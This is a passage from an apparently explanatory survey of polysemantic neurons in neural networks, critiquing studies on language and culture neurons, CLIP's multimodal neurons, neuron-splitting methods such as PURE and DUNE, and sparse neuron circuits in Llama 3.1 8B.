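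It is harder to separate a language from the culture of its speakers. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, applied the entropy method to texts about six cultures, including proverbs, survey statements about values, and social norms. On average, 43.3% of the neurons they found for a culture were also among those for its language.

Those neurons do not necessarily have two meanings. A neuron that simply detects German could appear in both sets, because some of the German material is written in German, such as "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" ("family is important in my life"). The 56.7% may also respond to style rather than culture, since proverbs and survey statements are written differently from Wikipedia. Translation would help here too, because a neuron for German customs should also respond to a description of them in Persian.

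*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that language neurons move the model's internal representations between a space of meanings shared by all languages and a separate space for each language. This would explain why these neurons are active on so many topics. A neuron that helps turn any meaning into French should fire on French text about any topic, without being polysemantic.

### Neurons shared by languages and tasks

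Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, came closer to the translation test. They gave BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual model, the same examples in ten languages and recorded which neurons had a positive activation at the last token. For each example, they sorted the neurons into four types. In a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the shares were roughly as follows:

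| Type | Active in | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All-shared | All ten languages | 9.9% |
| Partial-shared | Some of the languages | 10.3% |
| Specific | One language | 3.1% |
| Non-activated | None | 76.7% |

Almost no neuron kept the same type across all the examples in a task. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence against earlier work that gave each neuron a fixed type. But even a neuron with a single meaning would change type. For example, a neuron that responds only to floods should be all-shared on an example about floods and non-activated on most others. A neuron that is specific to French on one example and to Thai on another is a better candidate for having several meanings. Testing this would require reading both examples and checking that both activations are strong, since an activation just above zero is enough to change a neuron's type.

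All-shared neurons had by far the largest effect on the model's answers. Switching them off reduced accuracy in German from 41.8% to 3.5%, while switching off the specific neurons left it at 41.7%. The task has only three possible answers, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. A score of 3.5% suggests that the model mostly stopped giving valid answers, so the neurons may support something as general as following the instructions.

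### Why overlap is weaker evidence than unrelated triggers

In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) looked for neurons that help Llama-2-7B answer particular multiple-choice questions. They gradually raised a neuron's value from zero to its normal level and added up the resulting changes in the probability of the correct answer. They gave less weight to neurons that mattered for many questions, and removed those that appeared for more than 30% of the questions. Many of the removed neurons promoted common words or the letters of the answer options.

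Chen and colleagues pooled the remaining neurons for each of six school subjects and six languages. The subjects shared more neurons than the languages did. They conclude that the model tends to store concepts from several subjects in a single polysemantic neuron, while language neurons mostly encode one language.

A neuron with one meaning can be useful in two subjects, so the overlap does not establish that the neurons are polysemantic. For example, a neuron for population growth could help with both biology and geography questions, one of the pairs with the most overlap. The overlap also depends on how the researchers divided the subjects. If they had combined biology and geography into "natural sciences", the overlap between them would have disappeared without any change in the neurons.

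The comparison between subjects and languages is also uneven. All six sets of subject questions come from an English exam benchmark and share a style, while the language questions differ in language and often in script. Some of the neurons shared by biology and geography could therefore respond to English exam questions in general.

Chance could add to the difference. Llama-2-7B has about 352,000 neurons, so two random sets of 1,000 would share about three. If both sets came from the same six of the model's 32 layers, they would share about 15. Chen and colleagues found that subject neurons are more concentrated in certain regions of the network than language neurons, so subjects would share more neurons by chance than languages would.

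Unrelated triggers are better evidence of polysemanticity because they concern what a single neuron responds to. A researcher could take a neuron shared by biology and geography, find the passages that activate it most in each subject, and look for a common topic. She could then translate the biology questions into Japanese and leave the geography questions in English. If the neuron no longer mattered for biology, English would probably explain the overlap. If it still mattered for both subjects and the passages had nothing in common, the case for two meanings would be much stronger.

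## Neurons that respond to both images and text

A model trained on images and text can have neurons that respond to both. Such a neuron is polysemantic if it fires on unrelated things, such as photographs of spiders and the word "mortgage", rather than on one concept in two forms, such as photographs of spiders and the word "spider". Researchers have studied neurons that respond to both images and text mostly in CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, and in larger models that use CLIP to process images.

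### How CLIP pairs pictures with captions

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture I and a text t into vectors of the same length. Training on pictures from the internet and their captions raises the cosine similarity of the two vectors when the picture and the text belong together:

sim(I, t) = ⟨M_image(I), M_text(t)⟩ / (‖M_image(I)‖ ‖M_text(t)‖)

To classify a photograph, a user compares its vector with the vectors for texts such as "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a cat", and picks the most similar text.

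People may write similar captions for a film still of Spider-Man, a comic drawing of him and an image of his printed name. Training should therefore favor neurons in the image encoder that respond to all three.

### Photographs, drawings and pictures of words

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found many neurons that respond to both images and text in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder. For each neuron, they examined the dataset images that activated it most, images optimized to excite it, and the English words that activated it most when shown as pictures. These results don't involve CLIP's text encoder, because the image encoder has learned to recognize written words.

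Neuron 244 in one version of CLIP responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to a picture of the word "spider". A person detector in the older classifier InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

These neurons also respond more weakly to related things. Goh and colleagues labeled about 650 images that activated a Donald Trump neuron to different degrees. Over 90% of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. The neuron fired less strongly for Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who worked closely with him. Another neuron responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Flags and country names activate it strongly, but its medium activations are mostly for people of African descent. Medium activations are much more common, so the examples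 that activate it most are a poor guide to what it usually responds to.

Some of the associations are harder to classify. OpenAI's summary of the research, *multimodal neurons*, describes a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America. Region and topic are different concepts, so these neurons could count as polysemantic under a strict definition. But internet captions often mention the region and topic together, so the combinations are probably not arbitrary.

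Goh and colleagues also showed that the response to text can change a classifier's answer. They wrote the same text eight times across each of 1,000 photographs and tested a classifier built on CLIP's neurons. Writing "trash" changed the answer to "waste container" for 95.4% of the photographs, and "$$$" changed it to "piggy bank" for 36.4%. They chose these texts because they had found neurons that respond to both the text and the corresponding object. The attack shows that the classifier does not distinguish the text from the object, but it could be misled in the same way if its neurons responded to two unrelated things. Whether "$$$" and a piggy bank are one concept still depends on what they mean to people.

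### Drawing one facet at a time

An image optimized to excite the Spider-Man neuron might blend a mask with some letters, or show only the mask. Goh and colleagues therefore developed a way to draw a chosen facet, such as faces, text, logos or architecture. They collected images of the theme and trained a simple classifier to distinguish them from ordinary images using activations in an earlier layer. They then optimized an image x to maximize

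f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the list of activations in the earlier layer, f computes the neuron's activation from them, and w holds the weights of the theme classifier. The gradient ∇f measures how much a small increase in each earlier activation would raise the neuron's activation, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

Suppose that letter strokes and the borders of road signs both indicate text, but only letter strokes excite the Spider-Man neuron. Rewarding everything that indicates text would add road signs to the image. The formula rewards only the letter strokes because the gradient for the borders is zero.

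This procedure can show what a neuron's text facet looks like, but it is weak evidence that the neuron has one, because the formula rewards text directly. A better test is to measure the neuron's activation on pictures of real words, as Goh and colleagues also did.

### Themes joined by their spelling

Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 neurons from the layer. They considered 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic with interpretable facets, and could not yet interpret the other 6%. They based these judgments on optimized images and strong activations, so they could have missed inputs that activate the neurons more weakly.

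Several polysemantic neurons combined themes whose names look alike. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues called such neurons conjoined and suggested that the themes overlap superficially in one facet, here spelling, and then spread to other kinds of image that have nothing in common.

Goh and colleagues offered three possible reasons why a neuron might combine themes with similar names. The network may have been unable to distinguish the words early in training and kept the combination afterwards. It may still confuse them in some cases, such as very large lettering. Or the overlap may make it more efficient to pack several concepts into one neuron, as the superposition hypothesis would suggest. The first explanation resembles what Cammarata, who worked on the study, now calls recursive generalization.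 Goh and colleagues also acknowledged that the similar names could be coincidences, since each theme has many facets and two themes might happen to overlap in some of them.

A researcher could test the spelling explanation with pictures of words such as "philosophy" and "philharmonic". If these activate the neuron too, it probably responds to the letters "Phil". Even then, photographs of Philadelphia and of the Philippines would be unrelated triggers, although the shared spelling might explain how the neuron came to respond to both.

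Another neuron responds to waste containers and related words such as "garbage", but also to necklaces, which have no obvious connection to either.

### A neuron's effect through later attention layers

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied how a neuron affects CLIP's output. They used versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a transformer. The encoder splits an image into patches and keeps a vector for each patch and for an extra "class token". The class token's final vector becomes the output.

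They had two reasons not to use simpler measures. A neuron in these models has almost no direct effect on the output, because its contribution mostly reaches the output through later attention layers. Ablation is also unreliable, since other neurons often compensate for the missing one. They therefore added up everything a neuron in layer l contributes through the attention heads of later layers, a route they call its second-order effect:

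φ(I) = Σ_{l′>l} Σₕ Σᵢ [pᵢ(I) · aᵢ(I)] · [P W w]

The neuron's activation at patch i is pᵢ, and aᵢ is the weight that head h in layer l′ gives this patch when it updates the class token. The neuron's output vector is w, W is the matrix that the head applies to the vectors it moves, and P maps the result into CLIP's shared image-text space. Only the first bracket depends on the picture. For example, if a neuron's activation is 10 on a patch showing a sail and 2 on a patch of sky, and a head gives these patches weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the neuron adds 10 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 3.2 times the fixed vector PWw to the output through this head.

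Gandelsman and colleagues found that each neuron had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images. They could also replace each neuron's effect with a multiple of one fixed direction, plus a constant, with almost no loss of classification accuracy. In layer 9 of a 12-layer model, this direction accounted for 48.2% of the variance in a neuron's effects, compared with 11.0% when they measured effects by ablation.

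Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, later separated the attention heads in a version of CLIP with a convolutional encoder. They found that each neuron-head pair has approximately one direction of its own. A neuron could therefore push the output towards different concepts through different heads, and a single direction per neuron would mix those concepts.

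### From a direction to a list of texts

A neuron's direction lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so Gandelsman and colleagues could describe it as a weighted sum of texts. Their algorithm chooses the text that best matches the direction, then the text that best matches the remainder, and so on. For example, if "yacht" is (1, 0, 0) and "cabriolet" is (0, 1, 0), the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0.1) becomes 0.8 × yacht + 0.6 × cabriolet, with a remainder of (0, 0, 0.1).

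They tried both the 30,000 most common English words and about 28,000 image descriptions from ChatGPT. With 128 texts per neuron, the approximations gave nearly the original classification accuracy. These are some of the texts with the largest positive weights for three neurons in layer 9, along with themes that might cover them:

| Neuron | Words | Image descriptions | Possible themes |
|---|---|---|---|
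| 4 | snowy, frost, closings, advent | Falling snowflakes; a person in extreme weather | Winter |
| 600 | tents, Svalbard, miles | A lightweight sleeping bag; a camper towing bicycles; a Border Terrier jumping | Camping; terriers |
| 2914 | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet | A stretch limousine; a pinstripe suit; a Bullmastiff's neck folds | Expensive vehicles; dogs |

Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that the neurons are polysemantic and give yachts and cabriolets as an example. That pair is not very convincing because both are expensive vehicles for leisure. The dogs are harder to connect with the other descriptions of neurons 600 and 2914.

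The algorithm would return 128 texts even for a neuron with one meaning, because no single text matches a direction exactly, and some of the texts may only correct small errors in the others. The number of texts therefore does not show how many meanings a neuron has. Images provide a better check. The images on which neuron 2914 had its largest effects included both cars and boats, and Gandelsman and colleagues found further concepts when they looked at the top 50 images instead of the top ten.

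### Predicting which images CLIP will misclassify

If an unrelated object activates a neuron that also pushes the output towards "truck", adding that object to a picture of a ship should make CLIP more likely to answer "truck". Gandelsman and colleagues used this prediction to produce misleading pictures automatically.

For each pair of classes, the researchers subtracted the text vector of the correct class from that of the wrong one. They chose the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions aligned most closely with this difference, positively or negatively. They scored each word by multiplying its weight in a neuron's description by the neuron's alignment with the difference, and adding up the results. A language model wrote picture descriptions that contained the correct class and some of the 25 highest-scoring words, but not the wrong class. An image generator turned these descriptions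 into 100 pictures. The researchers repeated this three times and removed any pictures that showed the wrong class or lacked the correct one.

The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that CLIP misclassified as intended. For comparison, the researchers also chose words from 100 random neurons, from descriptions based on ablation effects, and by their similarity to the difference between the two classes, without using neurons at all:

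| Shown → intended wrong answer | Random neurons | Ablation effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The second-order method performed best on all five pairs, which is good evidence that the neuron descriptions contain information about CLIP's mistakes. However, the success rates are low and vary between runs. For birds and frogs, the second-order method averaged 8.0 with a standard deviation of 4.5, and similar words averaged 5.0 with a standard deviation of 2.9, so three runs are too few to show a clear difference.

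The experiment supports polysemanticity less directly because it combines 100 neurons and does not show that any one of them has two unrelated meanings. Some of the added objects may also be commonly associated with the wrong class. For instance, a dog in a forest could resemble a typical picture of a deer. A stronger test would take one neuron, add an object that seems unrelated to the wrong class, and check whether removing that neuron's effect corrects the mistake.

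### Visual, text and multi-modal neurons

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) studies neurons in the language model of LLaVA 1.5. A CLIP encoder turns a picture into tokens, which the language model processes along with text. "Text" here means ordinary text tokens rather than pictures of words.

Researchers ran 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions through a vision-language model and kept the 50 samples that activated each neuron most. They rescaled activations to run from 0 to 10, then counted a neuron as active on a picture if its activation exceeded 2 on more than four image tokens, and as active on the text if it exceeded 3 on more than two text tokens. A sample was multi-modal for a neuron if the neuron was active on both. They used the share of multi-modal samples among the 50 to estimate the probability that the neuron is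 multi-modal, and estimated the probabilities for the other neuron types the same way.

Of the model's 352,256 neurons, 5.4% had a probability above 80% of being visual, 14.2% of being text neurons and 5.5% of being multi-modal. Another 5.7% responded weakly to both pictures and text. The remaining neurons, about 69%, had no clear type.

A neuron counts as "multi-modal" if it fires on both the picture and the text of the same sample, even if the two responses concern different things. For example, a neuron that fired on pictures of zebras and on commas would qualify if the descriptions contained enough commas. If a neuron fired on boats in some pictures and on unrelated words in other samples, it would be a good candidate for polysemanticity but would not count as multi-modal.

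Xu and colleagues report that these neurons usually respond to the same concept in images and text. One neuron responded to pictures of doughnuts and to words for them, and another responded to airplanes and airports. Neuron 6100 in layer 21 is a less certain example. It fired on zebras and on the words "walking", "running", "interacting" and "standing" in one sample, and on birds, people and words such as "drinking" in another. Xu and colleagues suggest that it represents what the animals and people are doing. But it could instead respond to living things in pictures and to words ending in "-ing", which would be two meanings. Testing the neuron on a picture of a sleeping zebra and a sentence about a standing lamp would help distinguish these explanations.

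The automatic explanations predict activations too poorly to settle the matter. GPT-4o described 800 neurons of each type, and Xu and colleagues compared the activations predicted from these descriptions with the real ones. For multi-modal neurons, the average correlation was only 0.235. Descriptions based on random samples, instead of the samples that activated each neuron most, still reached 0.175, so most of the correlation did not depend on showing GPT-4o the top samples.

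Interventions provide some evidence that responses to both images and text can have a coherent effect. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes neurons in a transformer trained only on text that respond to particular image content. Changing their activations can remove the corresponding concepts from the model's captions.

### The MonoSemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score for how similar the images that activate a unit are. They rescale the unit's activations so that its lowest value across the dataset becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. For images n and m with rescaled activations ãₙ and ãₘ, the score is

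MS = Σ_{n<m} ãₙ ãₘ sₙₘ / Σ_{n<m} ãₙ ãₘ

The similarity sₙₘ is the cosine between vectors for the two images from a separate image model, usually DINOv2. The score is thus an average similarity in which pairs that both excite the unit strongly count most. In this invented example, two pictures of the same object have a similarity of 0.9, and a parrot and a ruler have a similarity of 0:

| Unit | Parrot 1 | Parrot 2 | Ruler 1 | Ruler 2 | Score |
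|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgment with 1,000 questions, each answered by three people. Each question showed the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. The majority agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was 56.6% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

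The best of CLIP's original neurons scored 0.01 in every layer tested. The best unit of a sparse autoencoder with the same number of units scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and type of autoencoder, and the best unit scored 1.00 when the autoencoder was 64 times as wide. Most autoencoder units scored much lower than the best ones. The earlier version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports averages between 0.03 and 0.17 for autoencoders of the original width.

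The comparison greatly exaggerates the difference because its "original neurons" are coordinates of the vector that passes from one block to the next, or of CLIP's final output. Like the coordinates in the BERT study, they have no activation functions of their own.

These coordinates can also be negative, which distorts the score. For example, a coordinate might be 10 on ten pictures of parrots, −10 on one other picture and 0 on 989 unrelated ones. Rescaling turns the zeros into 0.5, so the unrelated pictures get most of the weight in the average, and the score is about 0.0003 if their similarity is 0. An autoencoder unit with the same top ten images, at 10 on each of them and 0 on everything else, would score 0.9.

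The reported averages suggest that the score for CLIP's original coordinates is little more than the average similarity between two random images. These coordinates averaged 0.0135 in every layer, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004, so the score hardly distinguishes one coordinate from another. When Pach and colleagues measured similarity with a version of CLIP instead of DINOv2, their average rose to about 0.48, while autoencoders of the same width averaged 0.52 to 0.61.

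Like the SemanticLens score, this score depends on a second model. A Spider-Man neuron could score poorly if DINOv2 produces dissimilar embeddings for photographs, drawings and printed words. A fairer comparison would use CLIP's MLP neurons, count each neuron's weak activations as zero, and measure similarity with a model that produces similar embeddings for a picture of a spider and the word "spider".

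## Whether each meaning has its own inputs and effects

In most of the tests so far, a person or a second model judges whether a neuron's triggers are related. The network's weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on such a judge. If lipstick and wild boars are separate meanings of a neuron, different units in the previous layer should activate it in each case. For example, units that detect glossy surfaces might activate it for lipstick, and units that detect bristles might activate it for boars.

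### The contribution vector

Before applying its activation function, a neuron computes

z = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ + b

Here qᵢ is the activation of unit i in the previous layer and wᵢ is the weight from that unit. Each product is the part of z that comes from one upstream unit. Together, the products form the neuron's contribution vector for that input:

c = (w₁q₁, w₂q₂, …, wₙqₙ)

Suppose a neuron has b = 0 and four upstream units, which detect red gloss, smooth cylinders, bristles and snouts. Their weights are 2, 1, 1 and 2.

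| Picture | Upstream activations | Contribution vector | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick 1 | (3, 2, 0, 0) | (6, 2, 0, 0) | 8 |
| Lipstick 2 | (2, 3, 1, 0) | (4, 3, 1, 0) | 8 |
| Boar 1 | (0, 1, 3, 2) | (0, 1, 3, 4) | 8 |
| Boar 2 | (0, 0, 4, 2) | (0, 0, 4, 4) | 8 |

The neuron's activation is 8 for all four pictures, but their contribution vectors form two clusters. The cosine similarity is 0.93 between the vectors for the two lipstick pictures and 0.97 between those for the two boar pictures, but at most 0.23 between a lipstick vector and a boar vector.

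Including the weights filters out units that are active but contribute little. A unit for grass might be very active in pictures of boars, but if its weight is close to zero, so is its contribution.

### PURE's virtual neurons

Dreyer and colleagues applied this idea to the second-to-last layer of three ResNet image classifiers, including ResNet-50. Their method, PURE, gives upstream unit i the score

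Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is the unit's activation and Aₖ is the activation of the neuron under study. For a ReLU neuron that is active and directly connected to unit i, the derivative is simply the weight, so the scores form the contribution vector.

For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most and computed each image's scores. They then used k-means clustering to divide the images into two groups, each containing images with similar scores. Each group represents a "virtual" neuron, but the network does not change. A new image belongs to the group whose average scores are closest to its own.

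PURE separated lipstick from boars for neuron 1929, clock faces from birds for neuron 1506, and printed letters from orcas for neuron 1381. But k-means always returns the requested two clusters, even for neuron 1498, which seems to detect only lines, so two clusters are evidence of two meanings only if they are far apart.

To score the splits, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron and turned the crop into a vector with CLIP. They compared the average distance between crops in different clusters with the average distance within a cluster. PURE separated the crops better than an older method that clusters images by the activations of the neuron's whole layer. This held for all three networks and for two to five clusters. PURE's scores were close to those from clustering the crops directly with DINOv2.

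The older method does worse partly because a layer's activations depend on everything in the picture. Neuron 1028 responds to vegetation on the horizon, for example, but the rest of its layer also responds to any airplanes or boats. PURE also has a weakness when many of the top images belong to one class. For neuron 614, the lacewing pictures had such similar contributions that they affected how PURE grouped the images.

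### DUNE's subunits

PURE's virtual neurons are only groups of images, so researchers cannot switch one off. *DUNE* turns the clusters into working subunits by dividing a unit's incoming weights among them. It clusters the contribution vectors with a program that sets the number of clusters automatically and can leave out ambiguous examples. If an upstream unit contributes much more to some clusters than to others, only the subunits for those clusters receive its weight. Otherwise, all the subunits share the weight equally.

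For the invented neuron, the lipstick subunit would receive the weights (2, 1, 0, 0) and the boar subunit (0, 0, 1, 2):

| Picture | Lipstick subunit | Boar subunit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Lipstick 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Boar 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Boar 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so the subunits' values add up to the original value on every input. The network adds these values before it continues, so its output stays the same.

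The main experiment split units in the last block of DINOv2-B/14. This table compares the results with those of two kinds of sparse autoencoder. Coherence is the similarity among the 100 images that most activate a unit. Predictability is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between a unit's real activations and those predicted from a single concept. Both are averages over many units.

| Representation | Coherence | Predictability | Classification accuracy |
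|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| DUNE subunits | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |

The unchanged accuracy is useful to anyone who wants to work with the subunits, but it is not evidence that they correspond to meanings, because a random division of the weights would preserve the output just as well. In the other two columns, a random division scored only 35.7 for coherence and 13.4 for predictability, so the clusters must contain information about what drives each unit.

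Even so, a higher score does not show that the original unit was polysemantic. Splitting a dog neuron into a terrier subunit and a spaniel subunit would also make each subunit's top images more alike. The predictability score is still low, since a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variance.

The results also vary between models. In a vision transformer trained on labeled images, predictability rose from 11.3 to 42.9. In ConvNeXtV2-Base, a convolutional network, predictability barely changed, from 18.2 to 18.5, while the Matching Pursuit autoencoder reached 33.0.

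Deciding what counts as a unit is also difficult. In DINOv2-B/14, DUNE splits the 768 outputs of an MLP layer, each a weighted sum of 3,072 hidden neurons. Like the coordinates in the BERT study, these outputs have no activation functions of their own. The experiment shows that different groups of hidden neurons drive an output on different images, but it does not test whether the hidden neurons themselves are polysemantic. DUNE also clusters only the highest activations, so it can miss whatever makes an output strongly negative.

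The same applies to the experiments with two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B. In one layer of Gemma, DUNE had the best score for predicting how strongly a unit activates, but some autoencoders did better on the other three tests of interpretability. DUNE split output 543 of this layer into 24 subunits, even though a single description of the original output scored 0.93 at predicting its activity on new text. The number of subunits is therefore a poor estimate of the number of meanings.

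DUNE works on linear layers and on convolutions that process one position at a time, but not yet on attention heads. It also splits each unit separately, so subunits of different units can represent the same concept.

### One property reached by two routes

PURE and DUNE both assume that different concepts reach a unit through different upstream units. This is plausible, but a neuron that detects one abstract property may also receive it through different upstream units, so finding such inputs does not show that the neuron represents several concepts.

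Suppose the invented neuron's upstream units detected narrow chins, whiskered cheeks, pointed bumpers and sloping hoods. The table could contain the same numbers, with one cluster of cats and one of cars. But a neuron that adds up these parts might be detecting V-shapes, as Cammarata believes the famous cat-and-car neuron does. We therefore can't tell from the clusters alone whether the neuron has one meaning or two.

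The InceptionV1 neuron for dog heads that face either way is multifaceted rather than polysemantic, even though its contribution vectors should form two clusters, one for each direction. Similarly, the InceptionV1 car detector feeds neurons that respond to dogs, which shows that they have separate inputs but not that the inputs are unrelated.

Neuron 1506, which responds to clock faces and birds, may be another such case. Dreyer and colleagues describe its two clusters as white spots on dark round objects and white spots on bird wings, and consider them more closely related than lipstick and boars. Pictures of white spots on a plain dark background would help test this description. If the neuron responded strongly to them, the two clusters would probably be two forms of one pattern.

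Both methods also trace inputs back only one layer. Separate units for chins and bumpers could depend on the same detectors of slanted lines. Dreyer and colleagues suggest clustering over the full chain of earlier layers, which might show where two routes have a common origin. But nearly all routes lead back to simple detectors of edges and colors, so a common origin very early in the network would mean little.

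The test can also miss a real mixture if the neuron inherits it from an earlier layer. If a unit in that layer responds to both lipstick and boars, it could drive the neuron for both, and the contribution vectors would form a single cluster.

Neuron 271 is hard to interpret with confidence. It responds to dogs and toy windmills, and CLIP places the two kinds of picture far apart, but PURE does not separate them in the same way. Dreyer and colleagues think the neuron detects triangular shapes, such as a dog's ears and a windmill's blades. The contribution vectors fit that interpretation, but they would also fit if an upstream unit had already mixed dogs and windmills.

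### The effects of each response

A neuron has only one set of outgoing weights, so if lipstick and a boar activate it equally, it passes on the same signal for both. Whether the two have different effects then depends on what later layers do with the signal in each case.

Neuron 1929 would be fairly easy to check. Its layer feeds ResNet-50's final classifier, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of activations. ImageNet has classes for both lipstick and wild boars, so a researcher could look up the neuron's weight for each. If the neuron raised only the lipstick score, its response to boars might be an accident that other neurons have to correct. If it raised both, the network would be using both responses, as the stricter definition by Barez and colleagues requires.

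Positive weights to both classes would not show that the meanings are unrelated, because a neuron for some shape that lipsticks and boars share could have the same two weights. For a neuron in an earlier layer, the neurons it feeds might provide better evidence. A later neuron that uses the signal in the same way for both triggers, as an arrowhead neuron might use a V-shape neuron, would suggest that the triggers have a common property. If the triggers share only the neuron, later neurons should have weights that cancel the unwanted trigger, such as a lipstick detector that fur detectors inhibit.

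Ablation can test this more directly. Researchers could show the model pictures of one trigger at a time, set the neuron to its average activation, and record which later neurons and answers change.

*DUNE* reports a similar intervention on LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes pictures. For about 3,000 pairs of a picture and an object in it, the researchers looked for subunits that made the model more likely to answer "yes" to a question such as "Is there a cake in the image?" They then changed those subunits and checked whether the new caption still mentioned that object and the others in the picture.

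At its best setting, this removed the target from 69% of captions and kept 56% of the other objects. The original units at their best setting removed 55% and kept 41%, and the best of the four autoencoders removed 53% and kept 60%. The best setting is the one with the highest product of the two percentages.

The subunits therefore allow more selective changes than the original units. But the rest of the model receives only their sum, so this selectivity does not show that later layers treat the subunits as separate signals. Splitting a neuron for animals into dog and bird subunits would also make it easier to remove the dog from a caption and keep the bird.

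### Sparse circuits in the neuron basis

A circuit is a part of the network that accounts for a particular behavior. Researchers usually build circuits in language models from sparse autoencoder features, because they expect a circuit of neurons to be too large and muddled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this expectation on Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to continue phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with the right verb form, "have" rather than "has".

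They estimated how much each neuron influences the choice by multiplying two numbers: the change in its activation when the subject switches between singular and plural, and the effect of a small change in that activation on the model's preference. They kept the neurons with the highest estimates and set all the others to their average activations. A circuit's faithfulness is then

(m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

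where m is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. The subscripts refer to the circuit alone, the model with all its units replaced by averages, and the full model. If these differences were 3.6, 0 and 4, the faithfulness would be 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula but replaces the circuit itself with averages and keeps the rest. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because the model loses its preference without it.

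Arora and colleagues came close to both values with about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons. They count a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. Circuits of autoencoder features were about the same size. With an older method of estimating influence, the neuron circuits were somewhat larger than the autoencoder ones, so part of autoencoders' apparent advantage came from the method for choosing neurons.

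Circuits built from MLP outputs were about 100 times larger than those built from hidden neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because hidden neurons have their own activation functions and MLP outputs do not. This difference is also a reason not to treat DUNE's results on MLP outputs as evidence about hidden neurons.

Some neurons also had effects that matched their descriptions. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the instruction-tuned version of the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital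 of another state. Scaling the sixth group, "state", did not change the top answer.

On most of 50 questions about state capitals, changing the activation of neuron 8079 in layer 23 alone made the model name the state instead of its capital. This is good evidence that a single neuron can have a clear role in a task, although the researchers had selected this one for its influence.

These neurons could still have more than one meaning. A circuit is sparse if few neurons matter for one task, but each of those neurons may also respond to something unrelated in other text. For example, a neuron for plural subjects might also fire on DNA strings, and the agreement test would miss this because it contains no DNA. Similarly, the three neurons that together identify "social security" could form a sparse circuit for that phrase even though each also responds to other phrases.

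Some neurons in the Dallas circuit also have descriptions that do not match their roles. One neuron in the group that makes the model output "Austin" is described as "words ending in 'un'". The description may be poor, or the neuron may do one thing in this circuit and another elsewhere. To find out which, researchers would have to run the model on much broader text, find the neuron's other triggers, and test its effect in each case.

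Sparse circuits are evidence against the idea that every feature is spread thinly over thousands of neurons. If grammatical number were spread that way, 200 neurons should not have been enough.

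## Whether apparent mixtures share a common thread

Two triggers can reach a neuron by separate routes and still have something in common. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on October 15, 2026, Cammarata argues that nearly every neuron groups things the network treats as similar, and that people call a neuron mixed when they haven't spotted the similarity. He describes the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis.

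His employer, Goodfire, has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells interpretability products for language models and the life sciences. IBTimes UK reports that its valuation reached $1.25 billion in February. This interest makes replication by outsiders more valuable, though it is no reason to dismiss the essay.

### Five reasons a neuron can look mixed

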